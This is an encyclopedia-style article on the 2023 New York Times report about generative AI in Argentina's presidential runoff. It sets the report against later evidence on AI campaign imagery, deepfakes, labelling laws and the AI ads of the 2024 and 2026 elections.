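# "Is Argentina the First A.I. Election?": the 2023 New York Times article and how its forecast turned out

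## The article and the campaign it described

"Is Argentina the First A.I. Election?" is a news article by Jack Nicas and Lucía Cholakian Herrera that The New York Times published on 15 November 2023, four days before the second round of Argentina's presidential election. It describes how the two remaining candidates, Sergio Massa and Javier Milei, and their supporters used generative AI, software that produces new images, video, audio or text from written instructions or examples. The reporters took the campaign as a sign of what was coming in other democracies.

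Reprints have made it unclear who wrote the article. The Oman Observer's shortened version, *Is Argentina the first AI election?* (2023), names only Cholakian Herrera, whom Devex, a news site on international development, describes as an independent correspondent in Buenos Aires. *The Challenges of Governing AI-Elections* (Pomares and Arias González, 2024) credits the Times article to Cholakian Herrera and a co-author, and joint authorship is the safer reading. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reprinted a fuller text, with technical details and earlier examples that the Omani version leaves out.

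Massa, the sitting economy minister, was a centre-left politician from the Peronist movement, which had governed Argentina for most of the previous two decades. Milei was a libertarian economist and television personality who promised to cut spending deeply and replace the peso with the US dollar. Massa led the first round by nearly 1.8 million votes, but Milei won the runoff on 19 November by 55.7 per cent to 44.3, according to International IDEA's *Paradigm shift in Argentina's politics with Milei's presidential victory* (2023). Brookings' *Argentina dives into the unknown with lessons for future elections* (2023) attributes the result mainly to soaring inflation, a poverty rate of 40 per cent and anger at the political establishment. It discusses AI as a concern for later elections and does not list it among the causes of Milei's victory.

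### What "AI election" can mean

People have used the phrase for at least four different claims:

- campaigns openly use AI to make their material;
- AI-made fakes deceive voters;
- AI lets people deny real evidence by calling it fake;
- AI changes who wins.

An election can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, a street full of AI-made posters is good evidence for the first description but almost none for the last.

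A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* to make the point that successful deception has never required advanced technology. A lookalike, a slowed-down clip or real footage with a false caption can be enough. Both terms can apply whether or not the maker meant to fool anyone, so it is useful to distinguish openly artificial material, which is labeled or plainly not a real recording, from a deceptive fake, which its maker wants viewers to take for real. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing a real recording as a fake, and it grows as more people learn that convincing fakes exist.

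Loose use of the word "deepfake" has already distorted accounts of the Argentine campaign. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of misinformation law around the world, states that both candidates used AI tools to create deepfakes. Nicas and Cholakian Herrera applied the word to only one campaign production, a Massa video in which a fabricated Milei discusses a market in human organs. They mostly described posters, cartoons and film parodies.

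### How Massa's campaign made its images

Massa's team built its own image system on Stable Diffusion, an open-source model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Such a model learns from a vast number of captioned images, so it can draw a soldier or a zombie, but it will usually produce a poor likeness of an Argentine minister. Campaign engineers and artists therefore trained it further on photographs of the country's politicians. Nicas and Cholakian Herrera reported that the campaign could then quickly produce images and videos of any of more than a dozen leading figures doing almost anything.

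Massa's communications staff told the artists which message or emotion an image should convey, such as national unity, family values or fear. The artists then looked for a film, meme, artistic style or historical moment that would convey it. The campaign said its aim was to show that Peronism, then a 78-year-old movement, could appeal to young voters through pop culture.

The article opens with a poster that illustrates the process from prompt to print. The prompt, or written instruction to the model, asked for a Soviet propaganda poster in the manner of the Soviet artist Gustav Klutsis, "featuring a leader, masssa, standing firmly", with symbols of unity and power around him and an air of authority and determination. The triple "s" may be a typo or a deliberate label, since people who train such models often give a new face an unusual string of letters to keep it distinct from words the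 model already handles. The article does not settle which it was. The picture showed Massa in a shirt with what looked like military medals, pointing at a blue sky, while hundreds of older people in drab clothes gazed at him. Many of their faces were disfigured, a common fault in crowds generated by image models at the time. The campaign and its supporters printed this design and dozens of others and put them up in public spaces across Argentina.

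Some of the best-known images came from outside the campaign. Supporters used AI to depict Massa on horseback in the style of José de San Martín, a hero of Argentine independence. Octavio Tome, a community organiser who helped make the image, said Massa had been "too stiff" and that it made him look like a boss and very Argentine.

The Times attributed the custom model to Massa's campaign alone. Its reporters wrote that Milei's pictures appeared to be AI images, but did not report who had made them or with what tool. *The Politics of Generative AI*, a widely available summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly credits Milei's campaign with a custom model based on Stable Diffusion and says the campaign used it to draw Milei as a lion.

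### What the two sides published

Massa's images of himself were meant to make a staid minister look fearless. He appeared as a soldier, a Ghostbuster and Indiana Jones, on a fake cover of The New Yorker, and on posters that echoed Barack Obama's 2008 "Hope" poster. Context's *How AI shaped Milei's path to Argentina presidency* (2023), a report from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, also describes him as a Roman emperor and a boxer knocking out a rival, and traces the soldier image to footage from the war film *1917*. Much of this appeared on an Instagram account called "AI for the Homeland".

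Massa's team placed Milei in the films *A Clockwork Orange* and *Fear and Loathing in Las Vegas* to suggest that he was unstable. For Halloween, it turned him and his allies into cartoonish zombies. A mock film trailer showed Buenos Aires burning, with Milei as a villain in a straitjacket and Massa as the hero.

In the available reporting, Milei's side used a smaller range of images. Milei shared pictures of Massa as a Chinese communist leader and of himself as a cuddly cartoon lion. The Times reported more than 30 million views for these images together. Context reported about 3 million for a single picture, which showed Massa as an old-fashioned communist in military dress with his hand raised in salute. The two figures are compatible, since one covers all the images and the other covers one picture. Both count views, and one person can account for several, so neither figure measures how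 many voters the images reached or persuaded.

Observers disagreed about how deceptive the campaigns' use of AI was. Context's reporter found most of the AI images satirical, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Context that campaigns had used AI "to deliver deceptive messages to voters". Nicas and Cholakian Herrera were closer to the reporter's view. They wrote that the AI content the campaigns had shared so far was either labeled or so clearly fabricated that it was unlikely to fool "even the most credulous voters", though a few creations, including the organ-market video, had come close to disinformation. Their assessment covered only what the campaigns themselves had shared, so it left out material of unknown origin, such as a doctored video that appeared to show Massa taking drugs.

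According to the article, viral images that would once have taken teams of graphic designers days or weeks to make now took far less time.

### "First"

The article does not say that Argentina's was the first AI election, and the earlier cases it lists suggest that it was not. Earlier in 2023, a candidate for mayor of Toronto had used gloomy AI images of homeless people to show what the city would become without him. The US Republican Party had posted an AI-made video of the disasters it expected from a second Biden term, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a public health official whom many on the American right detested. *The Politics of Generative AI* also mentions deepfakes in campaign advertisements in India and South Korea. In Slovakia, a fake audio recording meant to deceive had circulated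 two days before the September vote, and Brookings cited it as proof that Argentina was not the first case.

The remaining claim is about scale. Both finalists for the Argentine presidency used AI images heavily, and one of them had built a system for the purpose. The day after the Times article came out, Moon (2023), in *Argentina's AI election heralds a new future for politics*, wrote with suitable caution that Argentina's "might be the first election where its use is so widespread". Others were less cautious. Firstpost's *Why are the polls in Argentina being called the first-ever AI election?* already treats that description as an established label.

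By 1 December, Druke (2023), in *2024 is the 1st 'AI Election.' What does that mean?*, was applying the label to the coming American presidential race. Panditharatne (2024), in *The Election Year Risks of AI*, wrote in April of the world's first AI elections, and so did Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, looking back on the year's votes in 72 countries. The label is of little use as a historical claim because it has been applied to so many elections, so it is better to test the article's predictions.

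### The forecast and its rivals

The broadest prediction was that AI, with its growing power and falling cost, was now "likely to be a factor in many democratic elections". "Factor" could mean that campaigns would use the technology, which anyone can check, or that AI would change how people voted, which is far harder to test. The article offers no evidence on whether AI changed votes in Argentina, and the reporters did not predict that it would decide any election.

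Henry Ajder, who advises governments on AI-generated content, gave the reasoning behind this prediction. The reporters explained that fears about AI in elections had long been speculative because convincing fakes were too difficult and expensive to make. Ajder told them that an "absolute explosion" of accessible and powerful tools had radically changed that. His argument does not address whether people will believe the fakes.

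Isabelle Frances-Wright made a second prediction, about realism. She was head of technology and society at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group that had signed a letter urging rules for AI in political advertising. She called the extensive use of AI in Argentina "a slippery slope" and expected that within a year "what already seems very realistic will only seem more so". ISD's *AI in election campaigns* (2023), the institute's notice of the article, says viewers could mostly spot the Argentine images quickly because of low-quality graphics or the campaigns' own labels. Better software would improve the graphics, and labelling depended on goodwill. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had just announced that political advertisers would have to disclose their use of AI, but the rule did not cover unpaid posts. Sacha Altay, a researcher at the University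 of Zurich whom Moon quotes, doubted that people who wanted to abuse the technology would disclose anything.

The third prediction, which is more implicit, is that people would come to doubt real recordings. The reporters described this as already under way. Massa's supporters had dismissed a genuine video of him looking exhausted, and Patricia Bullrich, a defeated candidate, had disowned leaked audio of an adviser. Massa told the reporters that it was "very easy to hide behind artificial intelligence".

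The article's forecast was mild compared with some others of the period. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest short-term global risk. The ranking was based on a survey of more than 1,400 experts and leaders in September 2023, before the Argentine runoff. The Forum's companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), quotes the warning that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" within two years, and adds that generative AI magnifies the danger.

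Sceptics had already argued the opposite. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published in June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that AI lowers the cost of making disinformation but not the much higher cost of getting it in front of people, and they doubted that it would make disinformation radically more effective. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) called the fears overblown. They argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume, that most people see very little of it, and that tailoring political messages to individuals has small effects at best.

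The sceptics and the Times reporters disagreed less than their headlines suggest, since both expected AI to become a common campaign tool. Kapoor and Narayanan had no doubt that "many more deepfakes" would appear in the 2024 American campaign. The two sides disagreed about whether AI would work on voters. The sceptics' evidence on that question was limited in a way that matters for Argentina, because Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on studies of wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media. They wrote that they could not rule out a larger harmful effect elsewhere.

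## Campaign material that is openly artificial

In the first of the phrase's four senses, an "AI election" is one in which parties, candidates or their supporters publish AI-made material that viewers can recognise as AI-made. Argentina's 2023 runoff clearly fits this definition. Some cases are harder to classify, because a labelled video can still misrepresent someone, and later viewers may see it without the label.

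### Obvious or hidden, flattering or hostile

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or disparages its subject. Some creators made their use of AI obvious with a label or watermark, but more relied on a cartoonish or exaggerated style. Most of the known Argentine material from 2023 falls into two of the four resulting categories.

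| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes": Massa as Indiana Jones, Milei as a cuddly lion | "Auth fakes", serious portrayals that the candidate has authorised: no clear Argentine case |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts": Milei as a zombie, Massa as a Chinese communist leader | "Deep fakes": the nearest case is the doctored video that appeared to show Massa taking drugs |

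The paper uses "deep fakes" more narrowly than usual, only for hostile portrayals whose artificial origin is hidden. Authorised fakes were common in India, where campaigns commissioned greetings in a candidate's cloned voice and dubbed speeches into other languages.

The categories came from 55 interviews with 72 people, totaling about 64 hours. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, the researchers interviewed fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation, whom they call defenders. In India, just after the national election that spring, they also interviewed creators, including political consultants, influencers and advertisers. Their explanation of why people make this material is therefore based only on the interviews in India.

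The Indian creators kept AI obvious for practical reasons, including the law and their reputations. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI startup, stopped making AI content for a time after a fake video of a Bollywood actress caused an outcry and the prime minister spoke against deepfakes. He later signed an ethical pledge with other technologists and began visibly watermarking his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, said the industry was so small that he would get no more work if colleagues caught him doing something shady.

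Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had "purposefully made it more cartoony" so that viewers would know an image was not real. He thought that people who follow the story behind an image do not care whether it is real, and that the message still reaches them.

Daepp and colleagues contrast this explanation with that of sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan, who stressed the cost of distribution. The interviews suggest that fear of prosecution and disgrace also restrains people the public can identify. It has much less effect on anonymous accounts or operators abroad. The sample probably makes the trade look more scrupulous than it is, because people who make undisclosed fakes for a living have good reason to avoid researchers.

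The explanation fits at least what Massa's team did. Its account was called "AI for the Homeland," so anyone who saw the name knew that the images were made with A.I. and which side had made them.

### Videos that are hard to place

The organ-market video, posted on the same account, shows a fabricated Milei inviting parents to think of their children as long-term investments because of the economic potential of their organs. The caption said the campaign had asked an artificial intelligence to help Milei describe the business. Nicas and Cholakian Herrera noted that the real Milei had said such a market was philosophically compatible with his libertarian views. A viewer could therefore know the footage was fake and still take the speech as a fair summary of his position.

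When the reporters showed Massa the video, he said, "I don't agree with that use." His spokesman later insisted that the post was a joke and clearly labelled. The label was clear, but Massa still had reason to be uneasy, because viewers who know that a politician never spoke the words on screen may still not know whether the politician believes anything like them.

In 2025, an AI parody of Axel Kicillof, the Peronist governor of Buenos Aires province, carried a label on TikTok, but other people then reposted it as real. The parody could become a deceptive fake without any change to its picture or sound. A label in a caption or an app's interface is lost when someone downloads the file, and even a watermark inside the frame can be cropped out. Because the original maker may not have meant to fool anyone, it makes more sense to classify each posting separately than to give the video a single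 classification.

The third case comes from Texas, where the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, published an ad in March 2026 with an AI-made version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes him beaming in front of a Texas flag and reciting social media posts that the real Talarico had written years before. One of them calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The ad also includes invented remarks, such as "So true. So true." It is labelled "AI-generated" in faint type.

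Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, said Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words". Talarico's spokesman accused his opponents of making deepfakes to mislead Texans, The Express Tribune reported. Rodriguez's defence holds for the posts but not for the asides and the smug delivery, which the committee invented, and viewers can't tell from the label which parts are which. Someone who notices the faint lettering sees an obvious fake, but someone who misses it sees what looks like a confession on camera. The same ad can belong in two of the four categories, depending on the viewer.

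### What a label achieves

American lawmakers have mainly responded by requiring labels. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly disclaimer rules. No federal law covers such ads. Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election, so the March ad fell well outside the period.

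Experiments suggest that AI labels on political ads have small effects, some of which lawmakers did not intend. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates* (2024), the researcher Scott Brennen described a test of these labels. Viewers thought less of candidates who used AI if the candidates belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party, but not necessarily if they belonged to the opposing party. The effects were small in part because many viewers never noticed the label. Respondents gave the least support to requiring labels only on deceptive uses, the policy most of the states had adopted.

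The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body, ran an experiment in which it added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos. People who saw a disclaimer distrusted the content significantly more and were less receptive to the message, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. FiftyPlusOne infers that an AI ad attacking Talarico might make voters more sceptical of the charge against him.

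That is possible, but a viewer can distrust an ad, dislike the people who paid for it, and still think worse of the person it attacks. Brennen's main finding concerns opinion of the candidate who uses AI, so it provides little evidence about the damage to the target. The consultants' experiment also points to a drawback of labelling, since some of the videos that carried an AI disclaimer were real. A disclaimer that lowers trust in any video it appears on helps viewers only when the video is artificial.

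### The practice after Argentina

The most successful openly artificial campaign material of 2024 was probably the chubby-cheeked cartoon avatar that Prabowo Subianto used in his run for president of Indonesia. Activists accused Prabowo, a former general, of human rights abuses, and the avatar made him look cuddly and harmless. It was a soft fake, like Milei's lion, and no one could have mistaken it for a photograph.

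Golkar, a party that supported Prabowo, went further by using AI to recreate Suharto, the former dictator, who died in 2008. In a video that the party's deputy chairman posted on X, the AI-made Suharto endorses Golkar's candidates and says they will "continue my dream of Indonesia's progress" (Michigan Public, 2024). Viewers who knew Suharto was dead could not mistake the video for a new recording, but he could not authorise it either, so it fits none of the four categories neatly.

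American campaigns were more cautious that year. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, cites a November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington. The study found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. Evidence about motives in that election comes largely from interviews. A report in the Social Science Research Council's collection draws on 20 interviews with consultants, AI vendors and others from both parties, half conducted before the November vote and half after. It mentions campaigns that gained wide press coverage for their use of AI and then lost.

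Like the restraint the Indian creators described, fear of a bad reception holds campaigns back only as long as audiences react badly. By December 2025 Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought this fear was already weakening, telling Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that the norms of 2024 "definitely are beginning to erode" in both parties. He added that many of the laws required disclosure but didn't stop the practice, and that social media and AI companies had little political incentive to step in. His colleague Isabel Linzer later told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had been "a really normalizing force".

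Both parties used AI in the Texas primaries early in 2026, and some of the results were too hard to recognise to count as openly artificial. When The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an ad that showed the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt in a polling place, it relied on detection software, which can err, and on small visual oddities such as blurred signs, a strangely folded flag and slightly unnatural movement.

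In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, published six other ads, which mocked Talarico. One put him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Another made him a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". The ads were displayed roughly 1.4 million times on Facebook. Few people could have believed that Talarico had filmed the song, but Tuquero found that its lyrics misstated his position. They implied that he favoured changing children's gender, whereas he had said that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. A third ad showed him rolling out a welcome mat at a border fence. Talarico had spoken of both a welcome mat and "a lock on the door", and his critics had also been leaving out the lock in conventional attacks.

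In 2023, Massa's artists put much of their effort into making their own candidate look heroic. In the midterms, by contrast, campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

### Counting the ads of 2026

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists that tracks American election advertising. It published its first count in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and its second in September in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the third.

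| Date of count | Ads identified | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% |

A week after the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave that amount as the final figure and reported that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck's short Nieman Lab item refers readers to the original report by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, which owns PolitiFact.

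The researchers found the ads by following news reports about AI ads, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having their own coders flag suspicious visuals, which the team then checked. AdImpact, a company that monitors advertising, estimated the spending. The project calls every total an undercount. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said it could catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate in Maine on the back, but missed subtler uses.

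The method may also explain some of the apparent decline in labelling. In May the coders had only just started, so the list depended heavily on press reports and on searches for disclaimers, which turn up labelled ads. Once coders began to find ads by eye, the labelled share was likely to fall even if sponsors labelled their ads as often as before. Sponsors may well have become less open too, but the three percentages are not enough to show that.

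A missing disclaimer also doesn't prove an intention to deceive. In September, 69 per cent of the ads had none, and those ads accounted for 78 per cent of the spending. Some of them were surely too absurd to need one. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, connect the lack of disclosure to differences between state laws, under which a sponsor may have to label an ad in one state but not in another.

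The growth is still real. Twenty of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of April, and the project had identified less than $50,000 in spending for the whole 2024 cycle. Deck's multiple, "more than 3,000 times" the 2024 amount, is so high largely because that amount was so small. The sums are modest compared with other political advertising. Advertisers on both sides spent about $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). That is about two and a half times the final figure for AI ads over the whole cycle.

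The $187 million is also what the campaigns paid to show the ads, not to make them. Kapoor and Narayanan had said AI would not reduce this expense.

Much of the industry's use of AI is not visible in its ads, including drafting scripts, analysing data and writing fundraising emails. Greenwood cites an AAPC survey in which 83 per cent of political professionals used AI tools at least weekly, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. More Republicans than Democrats reported daily use, which suggests that the partisan gap in the ads reflects a difference in habits as well as the kind of ad that researchers can spot.

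### Whether the ads worked

After the vote, NPR reported that the AI ads had not swayed voters. Republicans bought most of the ads and suffered losses in November, but this is weak evidence for that conclusion, because they might have lost more without the ads.

If an AI ad moved half a percentage point of the vote towards a Republican in a year when the national mood had moved five points towards the Democrats, the Republican could lose badly even though the ad had worked. Candidates who are trailing may also risk provocative ads, and AI ads would then turn up more often in losing campaigns without having caused the losses.

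Other advertising also makes it harder to judge the AI ads by election results. Republicans outspent Democrats in Senate races for several weeks of the autumn, by $267 million to $196 million in the two weeks to 11 October, so a defeat would be no more evidence against their AI ads than against their conventional ones. In Texas, spending on the Senate race passed $112 million in less than three weeks of September, whereas the ad campaign that included the singing Talarico cost a six-figure sum and was too small a part of what voters saw for the election result to isolate its effect.

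The same caution applies to victories. Prabowo campaigned with his avatar and Milei with his lion, but their wins don't show that the images helped.

In an October survey by the AAPC's foundation, 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84 per cent objected to an AI copy of a candidate's own voice. Such polls don't show whether the material works, because people can disapprove of a method that still influences them, as the long history of negative advertising suggests.

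Some experimental evidence points against NPR's conclusion. Researchers at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media and scored as high or higher for credibility, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. But this result is relative to real media, so if a genuine campaign video changes few minds, an equally effective fake also changes few. Measuring the effect of the midterm ads would require randomly assigning voters to see an AI attack, the same attack in conventional form or no ad, and then comparing how each group intended to vote.

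## Fakes made to deceive voters

Most of the alarm about AI and elections concerned deceptive fakes. For such fakes to change an election, five things have to be true:

1. AI makes convincing fakes cheap.
2. People therefore make more of them.
3. The fakes reach many voters.
4. Voters who could still change their minds believe them.
5. Enough of those voters act on the belief to change the result.

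Henry Ajder's 2023 argument was about the cost and quantity of fakes. It is much harder to establish whether voters see them, believe them and vote differently as a result.

### Argentina in 2023

Someone made the false video of Massa taking cocaine by adding his face and voice to existing footage. In the clip he seems to say how good the drug is. According to La Voz's *De Hitler a Milei*, the clip matched rumours that Massa was a user, and anyone who looked closely and scrolled through a few tweets could tell that the face was a deepfake.

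The clip also spread abroad. CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks, lists one by Aos Fatos in Brazil on 9 November and another by Observador in Portugal on 15 November. Few people in either country could vote in Argentina, so a worldwide count of views would exaggerate how many voters the clip reached. Massa lost the runoff by 11.4 percentage points, so nearly six in every hundred voters would have had to switch from him to Milei because of the clip for it to have changed the result. That is hard to believe of a fake that people could expose so easily.

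The fake endorsement by the footballer Lionel Messi appeared two days before the August primaries. A pro-Milei X account posted a video in which Messi seemed to urge Argentines to vote for Milei, with a caption that said the support was "100% real". Copies spread to Facebook and TikTok. EssentiallySports' *Exactly Seven Days After Cristiano Ronaldo, Lionel Messi Falls Prey* reports that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP used a reverse image search to find the original, a 2017 television interview in which Messi hoped for a better and safer Argentina without backing anyone. A second fake put false words over a June 2023 interview in which he discussed his move to Inter Miami.

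A fake picture also showed Messi endorsing Massa. *Desinformación electoral* (Martinetti, Slipczuk and Sohr, 2024) lists it alongside the Milei videos.

Most of the false content in the campaign was just as simple. Olivia Sohr, a journalist at the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, told Context that it consisted mainly of invented newspaper headlines and quotes. In one fake tweet, Milei's running mate, Victoria Villarruel, appeared to say she was sorry for diabetics, "but not with my money". A fake clipping from the newspaper Clarín, in which Massa appeared to propose charging fees at public universities, had already circulated in 2013.

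Ordinary editing could also make candidates appear to say or do things they hadn't. Someone altered a video of Patricia Bullrich's Jewish New Year greeting so that she seemed to slur her words (La Voz, *Está editado el video en el que Patricia Bullrich arrastra las palabras*). Someone else replaced the sound on a video of Milei and his supporters chanting a campaign slogan so that they seemed to sing the Peronist march (La Voz, *El audio del video que muestra a Javier Milei cantando la marcha*).

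Sohr thought AI could raise disinformation to a new level, but said that for the time being other methods worked equally well and were cheaper and simpler. This counts against the first step of the argument, because although AI had made video fakes much cheaper, a false headline cost even less.

Fact-checkers elsewhere in Latin America had a similar experience. Martinetti and colleagues gathered reports from organisations that had covered elections in 2023 and 2024, and none had seen large amounts of AI disinformation. Deepfake videos were mostly satirical and unconvincing. Audio was harder to check because it has no background details or distorted objects to reveal a fake. In Colombia, opponents of Alejandro Éder, a candidate for mayor of Cali, paid to promote an AI recording in which he seemed to say he had been a FARC guerrilla.

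### The 78 cases of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan tested their sceptical prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They took all 78 cases that WIRED magazine had collected from the 2024 elections around the world and judged whether the person responsible for each had meant to deceive. They classed an invented statement attributed to a candidate as deceptive, but not satire, an openly translated speech or a chatbot's wrong answer to a genuine question.

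They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and excluding those, 39 of 74 cases were not deceptive. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently wanted to improve their material rather than mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and had an AI copy of his voice read them to voters.

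For each of the 39 deceptive items, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what it would have cost to hire a photo editor, video editor or voice actor instead. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in WIRED's collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

This is good evidence that a campaign with some money did not need AI to deceive people. It is weaker evidence about how many fakes people could make without AI, because a few hundred dollars may be too much for a lone supporter, and someone who wanted a thousand different fakes would have to pay it a thousand times. The "half" is also a share of the cases WIRED happened to collect, which include chatbot errors that were not campaign material, so a different mix of cases would change the figure.

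The best-known deceptive fake of the American campaign was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reported that a New Orleans street magician said he had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. They also doubt that it worked, since recipients had to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them to stay at home. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days and fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

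### How the fakes compare in number and reach

Cheap fakes far outnumbered AI fakes in several of the counts Kapoor and Narayanan assembled. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In one Indian example, an editor cut "not" from a speech so that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict victory for his rival, Narendra Modi. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation fact-checkers rated on its platforms around the 2024 elections.

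All these figures include only fakes that somebody noticed. The most convincing fakes are the least likely to be recorded, and fact-checkers examine only a selection of what circulates. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list may have gaps. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries on its own list, although it began collecting them in September 2023. Counting items also gives a clip that nobody watched the same weight as one that millions believed.

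*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring exposure, because it examined the images people posted instead of relying on cases that were already notorious. It classified 5.9 per cent of election-related images as deepfakes. Most of these were benign or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1 per cent of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common but attracted more engagement than the others. This suggests that quality can help a fake spread, and the Argentine images of 2023 mostly lacked it. Engagement doesn't show that people believed a fake, since some reply to mock it.

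Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of 2024. They found no meaningful effect on the results there, in France or in the European Parliament elections, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). They later found far more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Their earlier finding that only 19 of 112 national elections had examples of AI-enabled interference may understate how common interference was because, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*, the 112 included elections that had not yet taken place.

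In evidence to the British Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute gave two reasons why AI had not meaningfully affected election results in 2024. There was little misleading AI content compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation based in Zürich, studied all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), lists 215 incidents of generative AI use in those elections. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one, and 69 per cent of the incidents "were described as having a harmful role", according to the summary reprinted by the blog Hodges' Model. Candidates and parties were responsible for a quarter of the incidents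 and foreign actors for a fifth, while 46 per cent had no known source.

IPIE (2025) called the use of AI widespread, whereas CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* wrote of "just 215" instances of disinformation. Both descriptions fit, since 215 incidents in 50 countries is an average of about four each. But CIVICUS is wrong to call them all disinformation, because the panel counted generative AI incidents of every kind. The 69 per cent doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's half either, because an obvious but vicious caricature can do harm without deceiving anyone, and the panel worked from media coverage, which is more likely to include harmful incidents than harmless ones. Describing an incident as harmful also doesn't show that it changed any votes.

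### Why 2024 was quiet

Kapoor and Narayanan, like Simon, Altay and Mercier, base their explanation on demand. They argue that people look for information that fits what they already think and accept it on weak evidence, so a false story mostly reaches partisans who have already made up their minds. A crude edit is good enough for these partisans, and additional fakes compete for their attention. Kapoor and Narayanan add that similar warnings accompanied the release of new AI models in 2019 and 2023 and did not come true, although the failure of warnings about weaker tools is little reason to dismiss warnings about stronger ones. They think this analysis applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters.

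Daniel Schiff, a technology policy scholar at Purdue University who helped build a database of political deepfakes, gave more credit to precautions, telling Tuquero that detection, public awareness and bans "all mattered". By the end of 2024, 16 American states had passed laws on AI in elections. OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services, and OpenAI and Meta said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of leading politicians. Analysts at the Munich Security Conference also mentioned sceptical voters and the technology's shortcomings, and warned that the worst was probably still to come.

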